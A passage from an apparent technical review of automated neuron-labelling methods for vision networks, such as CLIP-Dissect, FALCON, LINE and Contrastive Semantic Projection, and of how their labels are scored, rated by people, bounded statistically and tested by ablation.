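Here p(t|x) is the probability that CLIP assigns to word t for image x, in a distribution over all the words on the list. The assumed probability that image x shows the channel's concept is m(x). It falls from 0.998 for the image that activates the channel most to 0.97 for the hundredth, and is zero for all others. The last term, p(t), measures how well the word fits the top images of an average channel in the layer.

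Suppose a channel has two top images, with m = 1 for both. CLIP gives "car" a probability of 0.6 on one and 0.5 on the other, and "wheel" 0.3 and 0.4. Multiplying across the images gives 0.30 for "car" and 0.12 for "wheel". If the average of this product over all channels is 0.10 for "car" and 0.02 for "wheel", the scores are log 3 = 1.10 and log 6 = 1.79, so the label is "wheel". Values of m slightly below 1 keep one odd image from ruling out a word. If CLIP gives the word a probability of zero on the hundredth image, that image multiplies the product by 0.03 instead of 0.

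The method labelled five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and over four hours for Network Dissection. Oikarinen and Weng judged the labels a good match for 65.5 per cent of 500 randomly chosen units. They warn that the method has difficulty labelling simple patterns in early layers, because it ignores where in the image a channel is active, and that it sometimes returns a higher-level concept than the channel warrants.

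It can also return a word for something that no probe image shows. With probe images from CIFAR-100, which contains no birds, it correctly labelled an output unit for the little blue heron. The images it used included dolphins and dinosaurs, and CLIP presumably rated some of them as more similar to a heron than others. Network Dissection cannot do this, because a concept absent from the probe images has an IoU of zero. But a person checking the label against the top images would find no heron in them.

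Oikarinen and Weng also compared the names of channels in the second-to-last layer with the classes those channels feed. Channels with larger weights to a class tended to have names closer in meaning to it, but the correlation over all two million weights was only 0.12, so a channel's name is a poor guide to its causal role. The correlation was higher, at 0.26, among the 50,000 largest weights.

### A written summary or an average

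*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) introduces Describe-and-Dissect, which labels channels with free descriptions instead of choosing from a word list. The method adds crops of the active regions to the probe images, so that small details can appear among the images that activate the channel most. One model captions these top images, and a GPT language model condenses the captions into a few candidate labels, such as "swimming shark". An image generator then draws each candidate, and the method keeps the one whose pictures activate the channel best. This step tests the candidates against the channel itself, so a label isn't chosen just because it sounds plausible.

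Cropping may do more harm than good. *LINE* attributes the method's weak benchmark results to crops that are hard to recognise, which cause the captioning model to produce broad descriptions such as "various perched creatures".

SemanticLens, by Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, doesn't generate any text. It averages the embeddings of a channel's K top images:

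v = (1/K) Σ_k φ(x_k)

where φ(x_k) is the embedding of the kth image. The label is the phrase whose embedding is most similar to v. The average represents the channel as a point in the same space as images and phrases, so one can also search for channels with a phrase, or compare channels with each other. However, every top image counts equally, and adding images that activate the channel less makes the labels worse.

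### Cats in cartons

All these methods rely mainly on the images that activate a channel most, and such images share more than the channel's concept. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a channel that responds to cartons. If many of the cartons in the probe dataset have cats in them, the top images will show cats, and the label may well be "cat". Images of cats without cartons would rule out that label because they leave the channel inactive, but these methods do not use them. More images of cats in cartons or a better captioning model would not help.

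The problem also occurs in real channels. In a ResNet-50, channel 1560 responded to a kind of palm common at holiday resorts, but SemanticLens labelled it "resort area". A person who inspected only the top images could make the same mistake, as with the curve detector whose top images showed clocks.

FALCON, an earlier method from Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023) in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, also used inactive images. It crops a channel's top images to the active region and uses CLIP to find the five captions, from a collection of 400 million, that best fit each crop. To score a word, it takes the highest similarity among the captions containing that word for each image, then averages over the images. A word that appears for two of three images, with similarities of 0.30 and 0.33, scores (0.30 + 0.33 + 0)/3 = 0.21.

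For one channel, the highest-scoring words were "white", "dog", "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". FALCON then searched for images on which this channel was below its average but the network's other channels had values similar to those on the top images. These images also produced the words "white" and "dog", so FALCON discarded both. The remaining words describe the komondor, a dog with a corded coat.

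In a study of 115 features, participants chose FALCON's words over those of MILAN and Network Dissection 86 per cent of the time. The comparison favoured FALCON, however, because the researchers asked which words fitted the top images but not the lookalikes, and FALCON selects its words by that criterion. Bouanani and colleagues also object that FALCON either keeps a word or deletes it, though a word that fits both sets of images may still be partly right.

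### Subtracting what the lookalikes share

Contrastive Semantic Projection makes the correction in CLIP's space, before choosing any words. For each top image, it finds the image with the most similar CLIP embedding among those that activate the channel less than average. It then subtracts what the two have in common:

v = φ⁺ − γ (φ⁺ · φ⁻) φ⁻

Here φ⁺ is the embedding of the top image and φ⁻ that of its lookalike, both of length 1. The dot product measures how much of φ⁺ lies in the direction of φ⁻, and γ sets how much of this part to remove. The method sums the results over all top images, giving more weight to those that activate the channel more, and compares the sum with the candidate phrases.

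In an example space with one axis for "carton" and one for "cat", a photograph of a cat in a carton has the embedding (0.6, 0.8), and a photograph of a cat elsewhere has (0, 1). Their dot product is 0.8, so full subtraction gives (0.6, 0.8) − 0.8 × (0, 1) = (0.6, 0).

| Subtraction | Result | Score for "carton" | Score for "cat" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (γ = 0) | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 | cat |
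| Half (γ = 0.5) | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.6 | 0.4 | carton |
| Full (γ = 1) | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | 0 | carton |

In CLIP's actual embedding space, the two concepts need not be at right angles, so removing the cat can also remove some of the carton. The lookalikes may also share part of the true concept. One unit in Bouanani and colleagues' tests responded to elephants, and its lookalikes showed other animals in similar surroundings. Full subtraction removed so much of what animals have in common that the label became "elephant tree", a plant, whereas half subtraction gave "African elephant".

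Bouanani and colleagues use the same pairs to generate better candidates. They give two grids to a model that reads images and text, one of nine top images and one of their nine lookalikes, and ask for three concepts that all the top images share and the lookalikes lack. For 200 units, this produced 529 different labels out of 600, compared with 390 when the model received only the top images. The labels also matched the units' activations better for most of the models they tried.

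They also tested the subtraction on channels of ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. Pictures generated from the new labels activated the channels more than pictures generated from SemanticLens's labels did. The difference was clear in ResNet-50 but slight in ResNet-101. The test covered only the 200 channels with the highest average activation in each network, so it doesn't show how well the method works on channels that are rarely active.

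### A test on skin lesions

The case study on melanoma, a skin cancer, used a CLIP-type model trained on skin images. Its units were features from a sparse autoencoder rather than convolutional channels. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a layer's values as a few active features out of many thousands. Bouanani and colleagues labelled 64 of these features, using 16 top images and 16 lookalikes for each, from about 25,000 photographs of benign and malignant lesions.

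The lookalikes made some labels more informative. The top images for one feature were close-ups taken with a particular technique, and several methods labelled the feature "trichoscopic close-up". The lookalikes were close-ups of the same kind, so the technique could not be what activated the feature. Contrastive Semantic Projection instead labelled the feature "longitudinal nail streaks". For another feature, the label changed from "hair shafts present" to "dense scalp hairs".

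Full subtraction did poorly overall because the skin images are so alike. The average similarity between top images and lookalikes was 0.96. At this similarity, full subtraction leaves a vector of length √(1 − 0.96²) = 0.28, which contains only the differences between the two photographs, including irrelevant ones. Half subtraction leaves a length of 0.56. But full subtraction had worked best on the ResNet-50 channels, so a user has to choose γ for each network, and Bouanani and colleagues have no principled way to do this.

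The case study scored the labels with a second image-text model for dermatology, measuring how well that model's ratings of each label correlated with the feature's activations. With candidates generated from both sets of images, the correlation was 0.25 for half subtraction, 0.22 for full subtraction and 0.23 for CLIP-Dissect. The standard errors were between 0.02 and 0.03, so the ranking is uncertain. The second model may also miss the same things as the first, and no dermatologist judged the labels. The case study gives a good reason to look at inactive images, but it is weak evidence that the labels are medically correct.

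### LINE: a search with generated images

A method that relies only on a fixed set of photographs can't distinguish two concepts if every photograph contains both or neither. LINE instead generates new images over several rounds to improve on its first guess. It starts with a scoreboard of ten ImageNet class names, five for the classes that activate the channel most and five chosen at random. In each round, a language model reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept of one to three words. An image generator draws the concept five times, with varied camera angles and lighting, and the concept's score is the channel's mean activation on the five pictures. After ten rounds, the language model tries to summarise the three best concepts in one phrase, which LINE scores in the same way. The label is the highest-scoring concept.

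For channel 1255 in the last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on scenes, the search included these steps:

| Round | Concept | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| Start | pool table | 0.88 |
| Start | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| Start | barbell | 0.62 |
| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

"Weightlifting" was not among the ImageNet classes, so a method limited to that list would have chosen "pool table". However, the search wasted three of its ten rounds proposing "parallel bars", "dumbbell" and "barbell", which were on the scoreboard from the start. After the third round, the search kept to weights and bars and did not explore what pool tables might have in common with other things. If the channel is polysemantic, the label covers only one of its meanings, and the high score of "pool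 table" is the only hint of another.

Across the networks that the researchers tested, the language model supplied the final label for 25 per cent of the units on average, and the starting list supplied the rest. In runs of up to 20 rounds, labels kept improving until about the fifteenth. The search can fail when none of the starting classes is related to the answer, as happened for a unit that responds to graduation clothes.

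Generated images reduce the carton problem but don't remove it. A generator prompted for a cat is unlikely to add a carton, but a picture of weightlifting will usually also show a gym and a person, and the mean activation can't show which of these the channel responds to. The mean also favours concepts that activate the channel most strongly, much as a high threshold does in Network Dissection, so a narrow label can score higher than a broader one that describes more of the channel's responses.

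### Agents and other recent methods

LINE's language model can only propose a phrase. MAIA, which Shaham and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives a model that reads images and text a set of tools to choose from. According to *LINE*, such agents can select example images, generate new ones and edit existing ones. For the carton channel, an agent could generate an empty carton and a cat on a sofa, compare the activations, and revise its hypothesis. This is closer to the approach in *Curve Detectors* than any fixed procedure is. OpenMAIA, from 2025, does the same with openly available models. The drawback of this flexibility, according to *LINE*, is a complex system whose workings are hard to interpret. An agent also has to choose the right experiment, and if it never tests a carton without a cat, it will do no better than a captioning model.

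Oikarinen and Weng's Linear Explanations (2024) describes a unit by a weighted combination of concepts, fitted to its whole range of activations rather than only the highest. When Bouanani and colleagues compared methods, its labels tracked activations over ordinary photographs best, but their own method's labels were better at naming what activates a unit most. Like LINE, DEXTER (2025) searches for text whose generated pictures activate a unit. It adjusts the text by following gradients, so it needs access to the network's inner workings, whereas LINE needs only the activations.

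### What the labels inherit from other models

Image-text models remove the need for a fixed list of annotated concepts, but the labels are still limited by what these models have learned, and that limit is harder to see. Radford and colleagues found CLIP weak at classifying satellite images and at detecting tumours in lymph node tissue. Suppose a channel in a pathology network responds to tumour cells, but CLIP gives the phrase "tumour cells" nearly the same similarity on every slide. The phrase's scores then cannot follow the channel's activations, so another phrase, perhaps one about the colour of the stain, will fit better even though the correct phrase is on the list. Oikarinen and Weng expect similar problems with astronomical images.

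Subtracting lookalikes doesn't solve this, because CLIP also selects the lookalikes. If it cannot distinguish two kinds of tissue, it may pair images that differ in the way that matters, or in several ways. LINE doesn't use CLIP, but it needs a language model that can propose the concept and a generator that can draw it. In the search for channel 1255, the language model proposed "weighted axis", which the generator could not draw properly, so the concept's low score is weak evidence about the channel. A generator trained on few medical or satellite images will have the same difficulty with ordinary concepts in those fields.

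The usual remedy is to use specialised models. Kalibhat and colleagues suggest that FALCON could label networks for chest X-rays with a medical version of CLIP and a vocabulary taken from radiology reports. In the skin study, general models produced vague, non-medical labels, so Bouanani and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to propose candidates. Specialised models are likely to help, but checking that they represent the relevant concepts accurately requires annotated images and medical experts, an expense that using CLIP was meant to avoid.

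### Channels without a clear concept

Some channels may have no good label in any vocabulary. CLIP-Dissect and LINE return their highest-scoring phrase for every channel, so a label is not evidence that the channel represents a single concept. Kalibhat and colleagues studied the final layer of several networks, including ResNets trained without class labels, and kept a feature only if more than ten probe images activated it above a high threshold. Only about 20 per cent of the features met this condition.

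The figure depends on the threshold, and some of the other 80 per cent may represent concepts that are rare in the probe images. Some features that passed were still hard to name. In a ResNet-50, feature 763 was highly active on both fly agaric mushrooms and underwater corals, and feature 1927 on both rockets and morel mushrooms.

Pairs of features were often clearer than single features. Images that strongly activated both feature 763 and feature 1927 showed only the texture of morels, while images that activated 763 together with feature 1007 showed coral reefs. Kalibhat and colleagues therefore extended FALCON to label groups of features that are active together. This let them describe much more of the layer, but each label applies to a combination of features, and feature 763 alone still has no single name.

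## Testing labels where the right answer is known

Hidden channels have no known correct labels, so researchers test labelling methods, including INVERT and CLIP-Dissect, on a classifier's output units, which training ties to known classes. They also use these units to test the scores that grade labels, then apply the same scores to hidden channels.

Output units are easier to label than hidden channels because training pushes each of them to respond to one class, whose name is often on the list of candidate labels. A hidden channel may respond to several things, or to something with no short name. Good results on output units are therefore only weak evidence that a method or a score works on hidden channels.

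### Drawing the label and measuring the response

*CoSy*, short for Concept Synthesis, is a test for labels written in free text. An image generator draws a set of pictures of the label, for example 50. The network processes them along with a control set of ordinary photographs, usually the validation images of the dataset it was trained on. The test then compares the channel's pooled responses to the two sets. One score is the AUC, here the chance that a generated picture activates the channel more than a control photograph. The other is the mean activation difference:

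MAD = (mean on generated pictures − mean on control images) / standard deviation on control images

Suppose a channel's responses to the control images have a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and never exceed 2.2. If pictures of a kettle give responses between 2.3 and 2.7, with a mean of 2.5, the MAD is 3. If pictures of a copper kettle give responses around 4.0, the MAD is 6. The AUC is 1 for both labels, so it cannot rank them.

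The researchers checked the test on 50 output units in each of four networks. The average AUC was 0.98 or 0.99 for the correct class names and between 0.44 and 0.49 for randomly chosen ones. The units responded slightly more to generated pictures than to real photographs of the same class, but the two ranges overlapped heavily. These results are good evidence that the test rejects labels that are completely wrong, but weaker evidence about labels that are nearly right, because a random class name is usually far from the truth.

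They then graded labels for hidden channels. In the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, INVERT's labels had an average AUC of 0.96, CLIP-Dissect's 0.95 and MILAN's 0.44. MILAN's labels included "white areas" and "nothing". "Nothing" deserves a low score, but "white areas" could be an accurate description that the generator draws badly. Every method also scored lower in the lower layers of a ResNet-18, but the colours and textures common in those layers are harder to draw than objects, so those labels may be better than their scores.

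### An AUC of 0.97 and a correlation of 0.08

*LINE* compares four methods on 100 channels from the same layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation on real images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.97 | 5.28 | 0.081 |
| INVERT | 0.88 | 2.81 | 0.048 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.87 | 3.56 | 0.033 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.85 | 3.40 | 0.066 |

The last column doesn't use generated pictures. SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP, rates how well the label fits each validation image, and the score is the Pearson correlation between these ratings and the channel's activations. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship. The paper prints LINE's correlation as 0.81 in units of one tenth, which makes it 0.081. (Another entry in the same units is 1.11, more than any correlation can be, so the unit must be right.)

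The two results look contradictory, but a rare concept can produce both. Suppose a share p of the images contains the concept, and these images activate the channel by MAD standard deviations more than the average image. The correlation between the channel and a yes-or-no record of the concept is then

correlation = MAD × √(p / (1 − p))

Each ImageNet class accounts for one validation image in 1,000. With LINE's average MAD of 5.28, the correlation for a class would be 5.28 × 0.032 = 0.17, even if every label were correct. The few images with the concept stand out, but most of the variation in the channel's activation occurs among the other 999 in every 1,000.

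LINE's actual correlation is about half of this. Real photographs may activate the channels less than generated pictures do, or SigLIP's ratings may vary for reasons that don't affect the channel. The labels may also cover only part of what the channels respond to. When the researchers joined LINE's three best concepts for each channel with "and", the correlation rose to 0.111, which suggests that incomplete labels explain at least part of the gap. For a concept in 1 per cent of the images, the formula gives 0.53, so 0.08 would be a poor result for a broader label.

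LINE also has an advantage in the first two columns, because it chooses labels by how strongly generated pictures activate the channel, and *CoSy* grades them in nearly the same way, with the same generator. With a different generator for its search, LINE's AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.95, still well above the other methods, so the shared generator accounts for little of its lead.

Choosing labels by generated pictures accounts for more of LINE's lead over INVERT in AUC. The best ImageNet class name on LINE's starting scoreboard had an average AUC of 0.92 before the language model proposed anything. INVERT, which chose from the same class names by the channel's response to real photographs, reached 0.88. In a ResNet-18, LINE's search raised the AUC from 0.92 to 0.97, while the correlation fell slightly, from 0.063 to 0.057. Some of the search's gains may therefore come from fitting the test rather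 than from better labels. But LINE ranked first or second on correlation in all six networks, so fitting the test does not fully explain its good results.

The list of candidate words also affects a method's score. For the same layer of the same kind of network, INVERT scored 0.96 in *CoSy* and 0.88 in *LINE*, and CLIP-Dissect scored 0.95 and 0.87. *CoSy* had added the datasets' class names to both methods' usual lists, and *LINE* removed these additions. CLIP-Dissect then had only common English words to choose from, while the LINE method still had the class names. The two papers also tested different channels, but a gap of this size suggests that such comparisons of methods are partly comparisons of their word lists.

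LINE also tested some labels by using an image model to remove the named object from photographs while leaving the rest of the scene. For channels labelled "volcano" and "steam train", the activation dropped almost to zero. This is more direct evidence than a correlation, because the surroundings are meant to stay the same. However, the image model sometimes left the object in place or changed something else. It also sometimes altered the resolution, which may lower activations by itself. Removing an unrelated object from the same photographs would show how much of the drop comes from the editing.

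### Scores for contrastive labels

Bouanani and colleagues graded Contrastive Semantic Projection, which subtracts what a channel's top images share with inactive lookalikes, with three similar scores. The first is the mean activation on pictures generated from the label, as a percentage of the channel's highest activation on any probe image. These are the results with candidate labels generated from both top images and lookalikes:

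| Method | Activation on generated pictures, ResNet-50 | AUC, four-network average | Correlation, four-network average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, full subtraction | 41.2% | 0.90 | 0.257 |
| Contrastive, half subtraction | 38.7% | 0.89 | 0.258 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 38.9% | 0.88 | 0.251 |
| Linear Explanations | 35.2% | 0.88 | 0.283 |
| SemanticLens | 34.1% | 0.85 | 0.248 |

Full subtraction is best in the first column. The standard errors there are about two percentage points, but its advantage over each other method was statistically significant when the researchers pooled all four networks and used the original word list. The AUCs are too close to rank, with standard errors of 0.06 to 0.08. Linear Explanations has the highest correlation.

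By the first measure, the pictures for even the best labels activate the ResNet-50 channels at only 41 per cent of the maximum on average. A perfect label need not reach 100 per cent, because the maximum comes from a single exceptional image, but the best labels are still far from complete.

The correlations are several times as high as LINE's, but the two sets of figures are not comparable. Two of the four models here are sparse autoencoders. Bouanani and colleagues also picked the 200 units with the highest average activation in each of the four, while *LINE* covers random channels. The units they picked may respond to concepts that are more common, for which the formula above allows a higher correlation.

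### Labels that are too narrow or too broad

A score is useful only if it falls when the label gets worse. Imagine a collection of 10,000 photographs in which a channel is on for the 10 photographs of dogs and off for all the others. Five of the dogs are black, and 20 photographs show animals of any kind, including the dogs. Five possible scores then take these values:

| Label | Active images that show it | Images of it that are active | AUC | IoU | Correlation |
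|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| black dog | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.71 |

The first score cannot distinguish "animal" from "dog", and the second cannot distinguish "black dog" from "dog". AUC barely changes for "black dog" either, because the other dogs are only five of the 9,995 images that now count as lacking the concept, and the black dogs still rank above all the rest. IoU (which here counts whole images instead of pixels) and correlation fall for both wrong labels.

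Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, turned this idea into two tests of 18 scores. They started from each unit's correct concept and a record of which inputs contain it. In the missing labels test, they deleted a random half of the "yes" entries, as if the label were too narrow. In the extra labels test, they doubled the number of "yes" entries by adding random ones, as if it were too broad. A score passed if it fell noticeably, by at least 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90 per cent of the units in both tests. The units came from vision and language models, and the scores also had to pass on simulated units that matched their concept perfectly. These are some of the results for the real units:

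| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when labels were added |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |
| AUC, as in INVERT and *CoSy* | 52.8% | 99.99% |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Share of active inputs with the concept | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |

Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the unit and the concept agree, counting the unit as either on or off. It does badly because most inputs neither contain the concept nor activate the unit, so accuracy is high whatever the label. This rarity is also the main cause of the other failures. On simulated units that were active on more than 10 per cent of the inputs, every score passed the extra labels test except the share of activating inputs that contain the concept.

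Only five of the 18 scores passed every test: correlation, IoU, the closely related F1 score, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision-recall curve. The researchers got nearly the same results when they replaced a concept with a real broader category, which is a less artificial error than random additions. They regard passing as necessary but not sufficient for a good score. Cosine similarity, for instance, passed but depends heavily on a unit's average activation.

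In a second experiment they used units whose concept was known, such as output units. They scored every pairing of a unit with a candidate label and measured how consistently the correct pairings scored highest, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives almost 0. Correlation reached 0.88, IoU 0.81, the AUC from *CoSy* 0.76, MAD 0.70, and the share of active inputs with the concept 0.67. The scores that passed the first two tests thus also tended to give the correct labels the highest values.

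A high AUC in *CoSy* therefore does not show that a label is broad enough. For a channel that responds to all dogs, pictures of golden retrievers may score as well as pictures of dogs. IoU or correlation can't simply replace AUC, because the concept is recorded only for the generated pictures. Some control photographs may contain dogs too, and nobody has marked them. Oikarinen and colleagues conclude that tests on generated images generally favour labels that are too specific and should not be the only evidence.

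Correlation on real images is better in this respect, but it works only for concepts that SigLIP can recognise.

### Ratings by people

People can replace SigLIP as the judges. Most studies show them a channel's top images and ask whether the label fits, which is the wrong question. Even with perfect raters, the answers measure only the share of active images that show the concept, so "animal" would score as well as "dog" for a channel that detects dogs. This criticism applies to the ratings that Bau's group collected for Network Dissection and that Oikarinen and Weng collected for CLIP-Dissect.

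In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) instead used people's answers to estimate the correlation over all images. Asking three people about every image would have cost about $600 per label, or $108,000 for the whole study. They reduced the total to $720 in two steps.

First, they showed raters a selection of images. A random sample would probably contain no example of a rare concept, so they favoured images likely to affect the correlation most, according to the channel's activation and SigLIP's rating. To correct for this uneven selection, they gave less weight to the answers for images that the procedure made more likely to appear. They needed about a thirtieth as many images as random selection would need to reach the same accuracy.

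Second, they allowed for mistakes. In a trial with clear concepts such as "lizard", 13 per cent of the answers were wrong. If a concept appears in one of 1,000 images, that error rate produces about 130 false sightings for one real example. The researchers therefore combined the answers with Bayes' rule:

P(present | answers) = P(answers | present) × P(present) / P(answers)

Suppose that the concept is in 1 per cent of images, and that raters err independently 13 per cent of the time. If two of three raters see the concept in an image, a majority vote counts it as present, but by Bayes' rule the probability that it is present is only 6 per cent. If all three see it, the probability is 75 per cent. Using these probabilities instead of majority votes reduced the number of ratings needed by another factor of about five.

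In the full study of two vision networks, Linear Explanations produced the best labels overall, ahead of newer methods based on language models. This agrees with the correlations in Bouanani and colleagues' comparison. The two studies are not fully independent, because both used SigLIP, one for ratings and the other to help choose images. One version of Linear Explanations also learns its labels from SigLIP.

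### Can people see a pattern at all?

A label can be good only if the channel's responses follow a pattern that people can recognise. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested whether people could recognise such patterns without any labels. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then had to pick which of two new photographs activated the unit more, so guessing would be right half the time.

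The study covered 767 units from nine networks and collected over 130,000 answers from more than 1,900 people. Participants were right about 80 per cent of the time when the examples were real photographs. They did worse with images that an algorithm had generated to activate the unit strongly, the kind Olah and colleagues used to study InceptionV1.

Larger networks were no easier to understand than smaller ones. The researchers had expected they might be, since a larger network has more room to give each concept its own unit. The networks ranged from 6.8 million parameters in GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) to 89 million in ConvNeXt-B, and one of the ResNet-50s had trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, and ConvNeXt and the vision transformers did slightly worse.

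The 80 per cent figure is for an easy version of the task, in which the two new photographs came from the extremes of the unit's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose photographs with less extreme activations, performance dropped sharply. A person who recognises the pattern in the top images may therefore be unable to predict the channel's ordinary responses. Participants could also answer correctly without a nameable concept, by matching colours or shapes they couldn't describe. The result suggests a limit on labels, because a short phrase is unlikely to help people much if they cannot tell from examples which photograph activates a channel more.

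### Statistical guarantees and their assumptions

All of these scores come from a limited collection of images, so the label that scores best on them may not be the best in general. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far wrong a score can be. They treat labelling as machine learning in reverse, because it is a search for a concept that matches part of a network rather than for a network that matches a human concept. Similar mathematics therefore applies to both.

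Their first theorem compares a concept's score on the probe images with its true score over the whole population of images. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the difference is no larger than r for every concept on the list at once. For accuracy and AUC, the margins are

r = √(ln(2|C|/δ) / 2n) for accuracy

r = √(ln(2|C|/δ) / (2nρ(1 − ρ))) for AUC

where n is the number of probe images, |C| is the number of concepts on the list, and ρ is the share of images that contain the concept. The label with the highest measured score then has a true score at most 2r below that of the best label on the list.

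With 50,000 images, 1,000 concepts and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.01 for accuracy and 0.33 for the AUC of a concept found in one image in 1,000. A guarantee that a label's AUC is within 0.65 of the best is worthless, because guessing already gives an AUC of 0.5. Accuracy has the tightest guarantee, but it failed both sanity checks. IoU is a better compromise. Its margin depends on the number of images in which the channel is active or the concept is present, and is about 0.05 with 2,500 such images.

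Such bounds describe the worst case, and the real error can be much smaller. The error in AUC for the output units of a ResNet-50 shrank quickly as the researchers added images. They suspect this is because output units separate their classes so well.

The theorem assumes that the list of concepts is finite and that the probe images are independent random draws from the population of interest. Most methods meet the first condition, but the second is harder to meet because researchers seldom draw a random sample of the images that a network will receive in use. A guarantee based on ImageNet photographs doesn't extend to drawings or to photographs from another source. The guarantee also applies only to how a label compares with others on the list, so, like INVERT's significance test, it cannot show that a better concept is missing.

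### Labels that change with the probe images

Yan and colleagues also measured how often a label changes. They drew 100 samples with replacement from the probe dataset, each the same size as the original, and labelled the channel again on each one. Instead of one label, the method returns a set, adding labels from most to least frequent until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs.

In a ResNet-50, the most frequent label appeared in 79 per cent of the runs for Network Dissection and 67 per cent for CLIP-Dissect. In a ConvNeXt network, the figures were 28 and 54 per cent, and covering 90 per cent of Network Dissection's runs took an average of seven labels. A slightly different selection of images could therefore have changed many published labels. Some of these changes may be harmless, since near synonyms count as different labels.

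A second theorem gives a lower bound on the chance that the set contains the right concept. It assumes that this concept is on the list and that its true score is higher than every other concept's by at least a gap Δ. A useful bound can require a large gap. With accuracy as the score and the same 50,000 images and 1,000 concepts, the formula limits the chance of a wrong label in a single run to about 9 per cent if the gap is 0.02, but gives no guarantee if it is 0.01. In practice nobody knows the gap for a hidden channel.

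The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all reuse the same probe images. If every carton in the dataset contains a cat, nearly every sample will support the label "cat", which will then look very stable. The set is a useful warning when it contains many unrelated labels, but a set with only one label is not strong evidence that the label is right.

Labels also depend on the number of probe images. When the probe set varied between 100 and 50,000 ImageNet photographs, CLIP-Dissect gave one ResNet-50 channel the labels "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", and another the labels "python", "sculpture" and "reptiles". Yan and colleagues judged that the labels generally became more accurate with more images, but adding images from the same source would not help with a concept that the source lacks. People can also deliberately corrupt labels, even stable ones with high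 scores.

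## Removing and splitting channels to test what they do

A label can match a channel's responses perfectly even if the network doesn't use the channel. To test whether the network uses a channel, researchers remove it and record which predictions change. In 2018, one experiment found that the most selective channels mattered no more than the others, which cast doubt on the value of labelling them. Later experiments found that removing channels greatly reduced accuracy, but only for particular classes. Researchers have since edited labelled objects out of photographs and split channels that respond to several things.

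### Class-selective channels and overall accuracy

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each channel favours one class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the channel's highest mean activation on any single class, and μ_rest is its mean over all other classes. The index is 0 for a channel with the same mean on every class and 1 for a channel that is active on only one. They then set each channel to zero in turn and recorded how much the loss on test images grew. They tested a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet.

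Removing more selective channels did not reliably do more damage. In the digit network, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective channels tended to do less damage. Almost all of this negative correlation came from early layers, and later layers showed none. Selective channels in the ResNet-50 were also no more important than others. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units "may be misleading", and that such units might even harm a network.

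Their index measures selectivity for classes, but most labels name something smaller, such as fur. A perfect fur detector for CIFAR-10 would have, say, a mean activation of 2 on cats, deer, dogs and horses and 0 on the other six classes. Its μ_rest would be 3 × 2/9 = 0.67, so its selectivity would be only 1.33/2.67 = 0.5. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test selectivity for features.

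The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the channel. On CIFAR-10, replacing feature maps with their averages did more damage than setting them to zero. One likely reason is that a channel is often zero when it detects nothing, so the later layers have learned to handle zeros. An average map gives them weak evidence for the concept in every image.

### Large losses in a few classes

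Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) ran similar ablations in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, but looked at each class separately. They trained an AlexNet on 365 kinds of scene, and one channel in its last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing this channel lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Overall accuracy is an average over the classes, so a fall of 0.2 points means a total loss of about 0.2 × 365 = 73 points, of which these two classes account for 38.

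Removing another channel, which responded to waterfalls, lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the channels in this layer, removing the channel lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points, but no single removal lowered overall accuracy by as much as one point.

Some large losses would arise by chance, since each class had only 200 test images and the researchers picked out the worst of 365 results. But they also removed random mixtures of channels and picked out the worst class in the same way. Those losses were smaller, so chance does not explain the difference.

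Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing more class-selective channels tends to cause less damage overall, but found that it causes more damage to the class that suffers most. They also trained a classifier on three copies of the network to predict that class from a channel's IoU with each Network Dissection concept. It picked the right class for 38.7 per cent of the channels in two other copies. Guessing among 365 classes would rarely succeed, so what a channel responds to is useful for predicting its causal role, although the classifier still got the worst-hit class wrong for most channels.

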